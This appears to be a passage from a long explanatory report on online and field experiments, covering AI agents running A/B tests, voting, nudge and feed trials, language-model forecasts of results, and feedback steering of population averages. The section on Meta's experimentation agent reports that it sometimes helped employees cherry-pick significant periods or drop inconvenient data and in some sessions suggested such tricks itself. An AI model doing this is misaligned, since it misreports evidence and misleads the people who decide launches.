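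One of the agents can also rewrite the reward, the formula the ranking model learns to maximise. The true goal is long-term satisfaction, which takes weeks to observe, so the agent relies on quicker signals such as how well the model predicts long viewing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some candidates score well on these signals but then fail with live users. Live testing filters out these failures only if its metrics reflect what users value.

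*AgentX* (2026) reports a three-week trial at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, where agents generated 374 ideas. Reviewers approved 106, the agents turned 100 of those into live tests, and ten did well enough for a full launch. Reviewers rejected most of the others because another experiment was already using the setting to be changed.

Only 2.7% of the agents' ideas led to a launch, compared with 5.1% of engineers' ideas. Each of the three AgentX systems still produced about 14 times as many launchable changes per week as an engineer, but increased time spent in the app by only 3.7 times as much, so a typical agent success added roughly a quarter as much time as a human one. If the 100 tests had 80% power and used the usual significance threshold, one would expect about two of the ten successes to be due to chance.

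A second Kuaishou system had fewer but longer attempts. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, let an agent revise its strategy for recommending products over five rounds, each tested on 10% of users. People checked for technical risks but did not change the strategies or judge their benefits. The estimated gain in sales rose with each round:

| Strategy | Time taken | Gain in sales | Interval |
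|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, round 1 | 1 day | 1.1% | −3.4% to 5.6% |
| Agent, round 2 | 1 day | 2.6% | 0.2% to 4.9% |
| Agent, round 3 | 2 days | 2.9% | 0.4% to 5.4% |
| Agent, round 4 | 2 days | 3.3% | 1.4% to 5.1% |
| Agent, round 5 | 2 days | 4.8% | 2.4% to 7.3% |
| Human experts, final version | 14 days | 2.7% | −0.2% to 5.6% |

The agent's final strategy probably increased sales in its test, but the evidence that it beat the experts is much weaker. If these are 95% intervals from independent tests, the difference of 2.1 points has a standard error of about 1.9, so chance could easily explain it. Tests of one or two days are also especially prone to novelty effects, and they cannot show whether customers later returned what they bought.

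Companies could test changes on fewer real users by first trying them on users simulated by a language model. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) considers how large a pilot on real people such a test would still need. A low-stakes change of a familiar kind may need no pilot, while a new kind of change with serious consequences may need real people for nearly the whole test, with the language model used only to generate ideas.

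Other companies give agents a smaller role. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) describes an agent that proposes and tests changes to a model for ranking advertisements, with human checkpoints. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at Meta that helps employees interpret tests but leaves launch decisions to them. The agent chooses which analyses to run, while ordinary software computes every number in its reports. The team had hoped the agent would automate decisions and even invent new treatments, but 45% of requests just asked for results.

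The agent also made it easier to cheat. Some employees asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result, or a valid excuse for removing an inconvenient day from the data, and it occasionally did so. In some sessions it recommended such tricks itself. Analysts' time used to limit the number of comparisons, but the agent can make another in seconds, and each adds a chance of a false success. Meta now audits completed sessions for these practices and for tests extended after someone saw the results. Daley and colleagues want launch decisions to rest on metrics, success criteria and a duration fixed before the test begins.

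## What large field trials have changed in voting, health and opinion, 2010 to 2026

Companies mostly use online experiments to study clicks, sales and time spent on a site. Since 2010 researchers have used the same method to study more important outcomes, such as voting, vaccination and political opinion. Messages have typically changed voting and vaccination rates by about two percentage points or less, while changing a default or a price has sometimes shifted behaviour by tens of points.

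### One message on election day

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook put a voting reminder at the top of the news feed for nearly every American adult who opened the site. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports that users were randomly assigned to three groups. About 60 million saw a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of the people who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had. Another 611,000 saw the same reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no reminder.

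The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. The reminder with friends' pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.72. The version without pictures had an estimated effect of 0.00. Yet 20% of the people who saw the pictures clicked "I Voted", compared with 18% of those who saw the other version, so the two reminders would have seemed almost equally effective if judged by clicks alone.

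The trial also measured interference, the effect of one person's treatment on other people, which most experimenters try to avoid. The average user had 149 Facebook friends, about ten of whom counted as close because they interacted with the user often. Each close friend who received the reminder with pictures raised a user's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points. Other friends had no detectable effect. This fits an earlier door-to-door trial, cited in *Social networks and voter turnout*, in which 60% of the effect on the person who answered the door passed to the other voter in the household.

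Bond and colleagues estimated that the reminder produced 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 through close friends. The direct figure is well below 0.39% of 60 million because they counted only people they could match to the records by name and birth date. The estimate for friends is very uncertain. When the researchers randomly reshuffled who had received the reminder, chance alone produced effects between about −0.18 and +0.17 points per close friend. With an error of that size, the number of votes gained through friends could be anywhere from under 100,000 to about half a million.

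Even 340,000 extra votes equalled only 0.14% of the voting-age population, too few to detect in the turnout totals. Because the reminder urged everyone to vote, it could change who won only if the people it mobilised leaned towards one side.

Facebook repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, matched 15 million users to voting records. Turnout was 74.08% among those assigned to the full treatment and 73.91% among those assigned to no treatment, a difference of 0.17 percentage points that chance could explain. After adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.24 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44. They estimated that the experiment added 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through close friends.

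The reminder probably worked, given two positive results, but other messages have not replicated as well. Gerber, Huber and colleagues sent recently registered nonvoters in Mississippi a letter assuring them that their ballot was secret (*The effect on turnout of campaign mobilization messages addressing ballot secrecy concerns*, 2017). Similar letters had raised turnout in two earlier trials, but this one had no effect.

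### Eight months of political advertising

Critics of such trials say that a single message is too little to show what a campaign can do. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, tested far more exposure. In 2020 Acronym, a left-leaning American organisation, spent $8.9 million on online advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states, but withheld them from a random group of voters. The people it reached received an average of 754 advertisements over eight months.

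The researchers compared turnout among 1,711,547 voters assigned to the campaign with turnout among 287,735 in the control group. All were aged 18 to 55, and Acronym's models placed them in the middle of the political range. The average effect on turnout was −0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to +0.17.

The effect behind this average varied between groups. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among voters who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. In the two groups between them it fell by 0.2 and 0.1 points. If these estimates were applied to everybody in the study, Biden leaners would have cast about 2,100 more votes, Trump leaners 1,500 fewer and the rest 1,400 fewer. Total turnout would hardly have changed, but the campaign would have gained something from the change in who voted.

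The evidence for this difference is not strong. The interval for the 0.7-point gap between Biden and Trump leaners runs from almost zero to 1.4 points. The researchers had planned to compare registered Democrats and Republicans, but party registration was missing for 72% of the voters. They added the comparison by estimated Trump support after seeing early-voting data, where the difference turned out to be largest, but before seeing final turnout.

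If the 0.4-point estimate is right, Acronym gained one extra vote for every 250 Biden leaners it targeted. It spent about $2.70 per targeted voter, so each extra vote cost roughly $670. The study could not measure whether the advertisements also changed whom people voted for.

Other work on digital campaigns also suggests that their average effects are small or absent. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports that earlier trials on turnout usually had null results, though some found small or conditional effects. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that averages can hide the effects of advertisements on the groups they target. The Acronym trial supports this argument because it found effects within groups, but they were smaller than half a percentage point.

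### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a clearer letter about an unpaid bill, without changing the options or prices. Several governments have set up nudge units to design and test such changes. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected all 126 trials run by two of the largest American units, covering 23 million people, and compared them with nudge trials published in academic journals.

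Nudges in published trials raised take-up of the encouraged behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points, an increase of a third over the control groups. In the nudge units' trials, the average increase was 1.4 points, or 8%. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which low statistical power made worse. Most of the rest came from differences in the topics and types of nudge.

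Selective publication exaggerates effects in the same way as picking winners from small A/B tests. Suppose many researchers each test a nudge that raises a 20% response rate by two points, using 500 people per group. The standard error is about 2.5 points, so only measured gains of about five points or more are statistically significant. If journals accept only significant gains, the average published effect will be about 6.2 points, three times the true one. With 20,000 people per group, the standard error falls to 0.4 points, so nearly every trial is significant and the published average is close to the true two points.

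The nudge units' average of 1.4 percentage points avoids this selection bias because it includes the trials that failed. An effect of that size is still useful when a city would send the letter anyway.

### Gym visits and vaccinations

A megastudy tests many interventions at once on the same population and measures the same outcome for each. Duckworth and Milkman (2022), in *A guide to megastudies*, recommend the method because separate studies, each testing one idea, provide little evidence about which idea works best.

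In 2021, the psychologist Angela Duckworth, the behavioural scientist Katherine Milkman and their colleagues published their best-known megastudy, in which 30 scientists designed programmes to get 61,293 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. There were 54 programmes, each lasting four weeks, according to *Megastudies*, a review of the method. About 45% of them significantly increased weekly visits. The most successful, which gave members a small reward for returning after a missed workout, increased visits by 27%, according to *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression*, or about 0.4 visits a week. Some of that increase is probably due to luck, since it is the highest of more than 50 estimates.

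Most of the gains did not last. Only about four of the programmes (8%) had a significant effect on visits after the four weeks ended. With so many comparisons, one or two would probably look successful by chance.

Fading effects matter less for flu vaccination, which people need only once a season. Milkman and her colleagues tested 19 sets of text messages on about 47,000 patients with upcoming doctor's appointments. On average, the texts raised vaccination by about two percentage points from a base of 42%, and the best set raised it by 4.6 points. Another trial tested 22 reminders on 689,693 Walmart pharmacy customers, including controls. The reminders raised vaccination by an average of 2.0 points over three months, from about 29%. The most effective one told people that a vaccine was "waiting for you", and neither experts nor lay people had predicted that it would do best.

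A third trial, published in 2024, covered 3.66 million customers of the CVS pharmacy chain. Reminders raised the share who had a COVID-19 booster within 30 days by about one percentage point. Also offering a free ride to the pharmacy made no further difference. Together, the three trials are good evidence that reminders work on one or two people in a hundred.

### Defaults and prices

A default decides what happens to people who do nothing, whereas a reminder works only if the recipient notices it and acts. In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that had begun enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they opted out. Participation was 86% among employees hired under the new rule and 49% among those with similar service hired in the year before the change, who had to sign up themselves. The company did not assign employees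 at random, but few other changes between one year's recruits and the next could plausibly produce a gap of 37 points.

Automatic enrolment greatly increases the share of employees who are in a retirement plan a year later, but it has only a modest effect on how much they save over a career. Many employees stayed at the default contribution of 3% of pay, including some who would otherwise have chosen more. People who are not enrolled automatically also tend to join later, which narrows the gap in participation, and many American workers withdraw their savings when they change jobs. In 2024 James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues accounted for these later events in nine company plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only about 0.6% of income.

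Prices can also have large effects. In a trial published in 2010, Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas randomised the price at which clinics in Kenya offered pregnant women bed nets that protect against malaria. Raising the price from nothing to 60 cents cut the share of women who took a net by 60 percentage points. Women who got a net free were no less likely to use it than women who had paid.

In a Swedish trial published in 2021, paying people about $24 to get a COVID-19 vaccination raised uptake by 4.2 percentage points, from 72%. That is about twice the average effect of the American flu reminders, but much smaller than the effect of free bed nets. Many of the Swedes who were still unvaccinated may have objected too strongly to be persuaded by $24, whereas the Kenyan women mostly wanted a net and were short of money.

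### Feeds and political opinion

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta tested changes to how Facebook and Instagram selected and ordered posts for users who had agreed to take part. One trial replaced the ranked feed with posts in chronological order. Others removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. Each trial lasted about three months and involved more than 20,000 people. The changes affected what people saw, and in some cases how long they stayed on the site, but had no detectable effect on political attitudes or on hostility towards supporters of the other party (affective polarisation).

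Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested a more precise change on X, formerly Twitter. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds, so the study did not need the company's cooperation. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to political opponents or contempt for democratic rules. In one trial, with 727 people, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen group. In another, with 529 people, it added more of them. The changes lasted seven days, in the summer of 2024.

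Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Seeing less of the hostile material made the ratings 2.1 degrees warmer, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. Each result only just reached statistical significance, but if the posts had no influence, two separate trials would both give a significant result in the predicted direction only about once in 1,600 attempts. Changing how much of the material people saw also affected their anger and sadness while they were reading, but not in the survey afterwards. The survey on party feelings took place the day after the trial, so it does not show whether the warmth lasted. Piccardi and colleagues published the final version in *Science* in November 2025.

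Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique for up to six months on Facebook, Reddit and X. They assigned 9,386 people to ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives, such as ones that favoured constructive posts or added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees.

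An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is very small for an individual. A randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less polarised than a randomly chosen person with an ordinary feed about 50.8% of the time. Only three of the ten outcomes that Stray and colleagues had specified in advance changed significantly. The altered feeds had no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, while time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, so a less hostile feed does not necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform.

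These results are consistent with Meta's. The Meta trial of like-minded sources could rule out only effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations, so it could have missed one of 0.027. Piccardi and colleagues also targeted hostile posts directly, whereas a chronological feed may contain as many of them as before.

A trial of X's own algorithm suggests another reason for the null results. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to spend seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Among these, the people who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions:

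| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Favours Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |

None of the changes in the last column is statistically significant. If the two switches had equal and opposite effects, switching the algorithm off would have lowered support for Republican priorities by about 4.7 points. The actual result was 5.6 points higher than that, with a standard error of about 2.3, so the effects are probably not equal and opposite.

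Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts users followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithm promoted conservative activists, and users who began to follow them kept seeing their posts after returning to the chronological feed. This explanation is plausible, but people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from those who accepted the default. Either way, an experimenter who switches an algorithm off and sees no change cannot conclude that it never had an effect.

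Neither switch changed party loyalty or affective polarisation. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues change more easily than political identities, which might take much longer than seven weeks to change.

All these trials altered the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms with many millions of users. Stray and colleagues expect the effects would be larger if a company changed everyone's feed, because people would influence one another and writers would have a reason to post less hostile material. But writers might also learn to express the same hostility in ways the ranking program does not detect.

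### Strong and weak levers

The interventions with large effects in these trials change what happens to people who do nothing, or how much money or effort an action takes. Reminders have small but reliable effects when people already intend to act, as with vaccinations. Messages that encourage reluctant voters to turn out have even smaller effects. Reranking a social media feed has small effects on hostility between parties and possibly larger ones on opinions about current issues, though the evidence for the latter comes from one trial with wide margins of error. Few researchers measured behaviour long after the intervention stopped, so the last column of the table is mostly blank.

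| Lever | Population | Effect | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting reminder with friends' pictures | US Facebook users, 2010 and 2012 | +0.39 and +0.24 points in turnout | Measured at one election each time |
| Eight months of online advertising | 2 million US voters, 2020 | −0.06 points in turnout; +0.4 among Biden leaners, −0.3 among Trump leaners | Measured at one election |
| Nudge units' letters and other nudges | 23 million people in 126 trials | +1.4 points | Varied by trial |
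| Four-week exercise programmes | 61,293 US gym members | Up to 27% more visits | Significant afterwards for 8% of programmes |
| Flu vaccination texts | 689,693 US pharmacy customers | +2.0 points | Measured over three months |
| Automatic enrolment in a savings plan | New employees at one US company | +37 points in participation | Long-run saving up by about 0.6% of income across nine plans |
| Free bed nets instead of a 60-cent price | Pregnant women in Kenya | +60 points in uptake | Women used free nets as much as bought ones |
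| Payment of $24 for vaccination | Swedish adults | +4.2 points | One vaccination |
| Less hostile content on X | 727 US users | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | Measured the day after |
| Five alternative feeds | 9,386 US users | 1.5 degrees less party bias | Measured while the feeds were still altered |
| X's algorithm switched on | About 1,200 US users | 5 to 7 points towards conservative opinions | Users kept following new accounts |

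## Forecasting a trial's result before it is run, 2018 to 2026

A field trial measures how people respond to a change by making it for thousands of them and waiting for the results. With a good enough forecast, a government or company could choose an intervention without trying it first. Researchers have tested this by collecting forecasts from experts, the public and language models and comparing them with trial results. The best forecasts distinguish strong interventions from weak ones fairly well, but they tend to overestimate the effects.

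### Experts, alone and pooled

In 2018 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope published a test of how well experts forecast experimental results. They randomly assigned about 10,000 online workers to 18 groups and had them press two keys in turn for ten minutes. They motivated each group in a different way, such as with a piece rate or a donation to charity. They then told 208 academic experts the average scores of three groups and asked for forecasts of the other 15. The groups' average scores ranged from about 1,500 to 2,200 points. An individual expert's forecast missed by 169 points on average. The average of all the experts' forecasts missed by 94 points and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Senior and much-cited researchers did no better than others.

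Pooling works because of a simple identity:

average squared error of the forecasters = squared error of their average forecast + variance of their forecasts

Suppose an intervention has a true effect of 2 percentage points, and three experts forecast 3, 5 and 7. Their squared errors are 1, 9 and 25, which average 11.7. Their average forecast is 5, which has a squared error of 9. The difference, 2.7, is the variance of the forecasts. Averaging the forecasts removes the error that comes from disagreement, but not the optimism that all three experts share.

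Such optimism is common. DellaVigna and Linos also collected forecasts of the average effect in the nudge units' trials. Most forecasters expected much more than the actual 1.4 percentage points, but nudge practitioners were almost exactly right. They had probably seen many trials fail, including ones that no journal would have published.

Choosing between similar interventions seems even harder. In the megastudy of gym visits, impartial judges could not predict which programmes would work best.

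Experts can also be wrong about whether an intervention works. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory tasks. The median forecasts were that 12% of novices would complete the three core tasks with the internet alone, and 27% with a language model as well. The actual shares were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that chance could explain. Virologists overestimated the novices even more, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, generally came closer.

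### How a language model simulates an experiment

The idea of testing messages on a simulated public is older than language models. *Mind the Gaps* describes the Simulmatics Corporation, an American company founded in 1959 that sorted voters into types, predicted how each type would respond, and advised John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign. Many of its predictions were common sense, and its attempt to model the 1962 midterm elections for the New York Times failed.

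In July 2026 Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and their colleagues published a much more systematic test in *Nature*. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The original researchers had registered all the experiments in advance, which makes it harder to report only favourable results.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4. According to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz, they gave it the design of each study, the answer scales and profiles of fictional participants, which included age, gender, education, ethnicity, party and political outlook. GPT-4 then estimated how each fictional person would answer in each condition of the experiment.

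The predicted effect is the difference between the simulated averages. Suppose one group reads an argument for a carbon tax and another reads an unrelated text, and both rate their support for the tax from 0 to 100. If the simulated people average 62 after the argument and 56 after the unrelated text, the predicted effect is 6 points. The researchers compare this with the difference between the averages of the two groups of real people.

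The predictions correlated strongly with the actual effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation was 0.85 in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), an earlier version of the paper with slightly different counts.

A model might score well because the results were in its training data. Ashokkumar and colleagues therefore looked separately at studies that were not published or posted online before GPT-4's training cutoff. The correlation stayed high, and in the earlier version of the paper it was 0.90 for unpublished studies. This is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't simply reproducing results from its training data. It may still have relied on similar experiments in that data, but human experts also rely on similar experiments they have read about. Open-weight models, which anyone can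 download, also produced high correlations.

The economist Steve Bickley reports that combined forecasts from the model and people were more accurate than either alone, as one would expect if people and models make partly different mistakes. For example, if two forecasts each have a typical error of 2 points, and their errors correlate at 0.5, their average has a typical error of about 1.7 points.

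GPT-4 generally did well for all the demographic groups, though it was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. The researchers also tested whether it could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. As Bickley points out, a model that refuses to write such posts may still help someone choose the most damaging ones from an existing set.

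### Right order, wrong size

GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two. A high correlation is compatible with this because correlation measures only how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. Here is an invented example with five messages, in percentage points:

| Message | True effect | Predicted effect | Half the prediction |
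|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The correlation between the true and predicted effects is 0.87, and the model correctly ranks E as the best message. But its predictions are off by 2 points on average, which is as large as the average effect. A health service that used them to send only messages with effects of at least 3 points would wrongly send C.

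Halving the predictions reduces the average error to 0.6 points. But the health service needs results from earlier trials to know that it should halve them, and the right factor could be different for a new kind of message or a different population.

Nobody has established why the model overestimates effects. Taz notes that human forecasters do the same, so the cause may lie partly in what both have read. Published effects are often too large, as the comparison between journals and nudge units showed. DIW Berlin's *Study on the Replicability of Social Science Research* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat 274 findings from 164 articles. Only about half were replicated, and the effects were often smaller than in the original articles. A forecaster who learned from those articles would overestimate effects. Another possible cause is that simulated participants respond to every word of a message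 that real people skim.

### Which errors cancel

A model can forecast an average well while predicting individuals badly. Suppose a researcher simulates 1,000 people in each group of the carbon-tax experiment, and each simulated answer misses the real person's by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 20 points. The difference between the two groups' averages then has a standard error of only 20·√(2/1,000), or about 0.9 points.

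Suppose too that every simulated person is too agreeable and rates any policy 10 points too high. This error is the same in both groups and disappears when the researcher subtracts one average from the other. But if simulated people also overreact to the argument by 3 points, only the group that read it is affected, and the predicted effect is 3 points too large. Simulating 100,000 people per group would reduce the random error to about 0.09 points but would not reduce the 3-point error.

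*Mind the Gaps* found only a weak correlation, 0.20, between digital twins and their human originals, but this does not contradict the results in *Nature*, because a simulated experiment needs only the average response. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports that simulations of named people were still unreliable in 2026.

Effects that differ between groups or circumstances are harder to forecast than overall averages. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, which recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction means that one factor changes the effect of another, as when a message works on young people but not old ones. Anyone tailoring messages to different groups needs to know the interactions.

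### Weaker results on megastudies

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. The correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

Part of the drop could arise even if the model's errors were no larger. The 70 survey experiments covered many topics, so their effects probably differed a lot. The interventions in a megastudy share one goal and one population, and their effects may lie close together. If the true effects have a spread of s and the forecasts have independent errors with a spread of e, the correlation is

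r = s / √(s² + e²)

When e is 2 points, r is 0.89 if the true effects have a spread of 4 points, but 0.45 if they have a spread of 1 point. A correlation measured across many unrelated experiments is therefore a poor guide to how well a model can choose among 20 versions of the same reminder.

Even a correlation of 0.45 would be useful for that choice. Suppose the effects of the 20 versions average 2 points with a standard deviation of 1, and that effects and forecasts are normally distributed. A version picked at random would have an expected effect of 2 points, the version with the highest forecast about 2.8, and the true best about 3.9. A company could do better by testing the five versions with the highest forecasts on real users.

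### Forecasts of field experiments

Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary settings, and their designs are often more complicated than those of surveys. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested GPT models on 276 field experiments published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024.

The researchers used Claude to extract each paper's design and conclusions, so that a different language model, a GPT model, could make the predictions. Claude also wrote two false alternatives for every conclusion. If the real conclusion was that housing vouchers reduce employment, the alternatives were that vouchers increase it and that the two are unrelated. The GPT model was given the design and picked one of the three options, 20 times for each real conclusion. In a second version of the test, it first had to list the factors that should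 determine the answer.

| Model | Correct when answering directly | Correct after listing the deciding factors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 78% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time. A fairer baseline may be closer to half, because economics papers mostly report that an intervention had an effect, and a forecaster who always ruled out "unrelated" would have two options left. The test also does not measure how well forecasters predict effect sizes, since Chen and colleagues removed the numbers from any conclusion that had them.

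The model averaged 78% accuracy across the 1,261 conclusions. It was right nearly every time on 71% of them and wrong nearly every time on 18%. Asking again therefore helps very little, because repetition removes random errors but not the ones the model makes consistently. Even if a majority vote over the 20 answers settled all the remaining cases correctly, accuracy would reach only about 82%.

GPT-4o was more accurate on papers published in 2024, after its training data ended, than on papers from any earlier year. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was not relying on memory. The check is weaker than the one in *Nature*, because economists usually circulate a paper for years before a journal publishes it, so GPT-4o's training data could have included early drafts.

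They also report that the models have trouble with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Their own analysis only partly supports this, because no topic had a significant effect on accuracy by itself. Some models did better on conclusions about ethnicity when the tone was positive and worse when it was negative, which suggests that they tend to avoid unpleasant answers. For GPT-4o in its most accurate setting, topic and tone together explained less than 2% of the variation in accuracy, which could be due to chance.

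### Training on past experiments

GPT-4 learned to imitate people as a by-product of learning to continue text. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained smaller models directly on this task. They assembled 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and trained existing models further on them (fine-tuning).

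Their best model matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than the same model before fine-tuning, and 13% better than GPT-4o, on studies left out of its training. (The conference abstract gives the first figure as 36%.) When they trained it on some conditions of a study and tested it on the others, the improvement was 71%. This suggests that researchers could test a few versions of a message on real people and use the model to forecast the results for the rest. These percentages can't be compared directly with the correlations in *Nature*, because a model can match the spread of answers more closely without forecasting the difference between two groups more accurately.

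Another approach keeps real people in every experiment and uses the model to get a more precise estimate from their answers. Suppose a model predicts an effect of 8 points from a very large simulated sample. The researchers also run the experiment on a few hundred real people and have the model predict those people's answers. If the predicted effect in this group is 7.5 points and the actual effect is 3.5, the model overshoots by 4 points, and the corrected estimate is 8 − 4 = 4 points. On average, this correction removes the model's bias, however large it is.

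The precision of this method depends on how well the model predicts individual answers. Giving the predictions the best possible weight reduces variance in the same way as adjusting an A/B test for users' past behaviour. With the twins' correlation of 0.20 between predicted and real answers, variance falls by only 4%, so 1,000 real participants give about the same precision as 1,040 would without the predictions. Giving the predictions full weight, as in the example, could make the estimate less precise than ignoring them. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when such methods improve precision. They consider simulated answers an unreliable replacement for human ones.

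### Newer models, real behaviour and other countries

The main results in *Nature* come from GPT-4, released in March 2023. Better models have sometimes made forecasts much more accurate. For one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions, GPT-3.5's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.07 and GPT-4's at 0.89, slightly above the 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. But in the field-experiment test, moving from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o added only two points in the more accurate setting. *Mind the Gaps* argues that training a model to be a good assistant can make it a worse simulator, because it learns to answer like one agreeable person instead of many different ones. Companies also change and withdraw their models, which makes tests hard to repeat.

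Most of the strong evidence concerns what people say in surveys, often minutes after reading something. What people do can differ from what they say. For example, clicks on Facebook's "I Voted" button were a poor guide to turnout. The tests that included real behaviour either had weaker results, as with the megastudies, or tested only predictions of the effect's direction.

All 70 experiments in the main test were American. A Serbian test, *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, used 27 models to predict how 1,511 people would react to social media posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.29 at telling likes from dislikes, and a conventional text classifier scored 0.36. Because the test measured predictions about individuals, it does not show how well the models would forecast an average effect in Serbia. Bickley expects simulations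 to be least reliable for people who are poorly represented online and for new or fast-moving issues.

Forecasts of lasting effects have been tested even less. Chen and colleagues gave the models the duration of each field experiment, but they analysed accuracy by year and topic, not by how long an effect lasted. Effects can fade, as most did in the gym megastudy, so even correct forecasts of its four-week results could have favoured programmes with no lasting benefit.

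## How far an AI could steer a population through averages

GPT-4's forecasts of experimental effects were about twice as large as the actual effects. An error of that size can badly mislead somebody who acts on a forecast once, but it does much less harm to somebody who can act, measure the result and adjust. This method, called feedback steering, requires a rough estimate of how an average responds and a way to measure that average repeatedly, but no model of any particular person.

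### Closing a gap by repeated correction

Suppose a health service wants 60% of older residents to have a flu vaccination each winter, and 52% do. Its lever is a payment to everyone who has one. Let e be the gap between the target and the actual rate (8 points at the start), b the number of points that each extra dollar really adds, and b′ the service's estimate of b. Each year the service raises the payment by e/b′ dollars, expecting this to close the gap exactly. The increase really adds b·e/b′ points, so the next year's gap is

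e(next) = (1 − b/b′)·e + shock

where the shock is everything else that moved the rate that year.

If the service estimates that a dollar adds 0.4 points when it adds only 0.2, it first raises the payment by $20 and gains 4 points instead of 8. The remaining gap is 4 points, so it adds another $10, and so on. The payment approaches the correct level of $40 even if the service never revises its estimate. The table shows the gap in percentage points for other errors, leaving out shocks. A negative gap means the rate has overshot the target.

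| Estimate of the lever's effect | b/b′ | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twice too large | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ten times too large | 0.1 | 8 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Two thirds of the true effect | 1.5 | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 40% of the true effect | 2.5 | 8 | −12 | 18 | −27 | 40.5 |
| Wrong direction | −0.5 | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |

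The gap closes whenever b/b′ lies between 0 and 2. Overestimating the effect only slows the correction. Underestimating it causes overshooting, which gets worse each time if the true effect is more than twice the estimate. If the lever has the opposite effect to the one expected, the gap grows from the start, although anyone watching would probably notice and reverse course.

Steering also limits the gap that shocks create. If independent yearly shocks have a spread of 1 point and nobody corrects them, they add up to a typical gap of 5 points after 25 years. With correction, the gap's long-run spread is the spread of the shocks divided by √(1 − (1 − b/b′)²). If the estimate b′ is twice the true value b, this is about 1.2 points.

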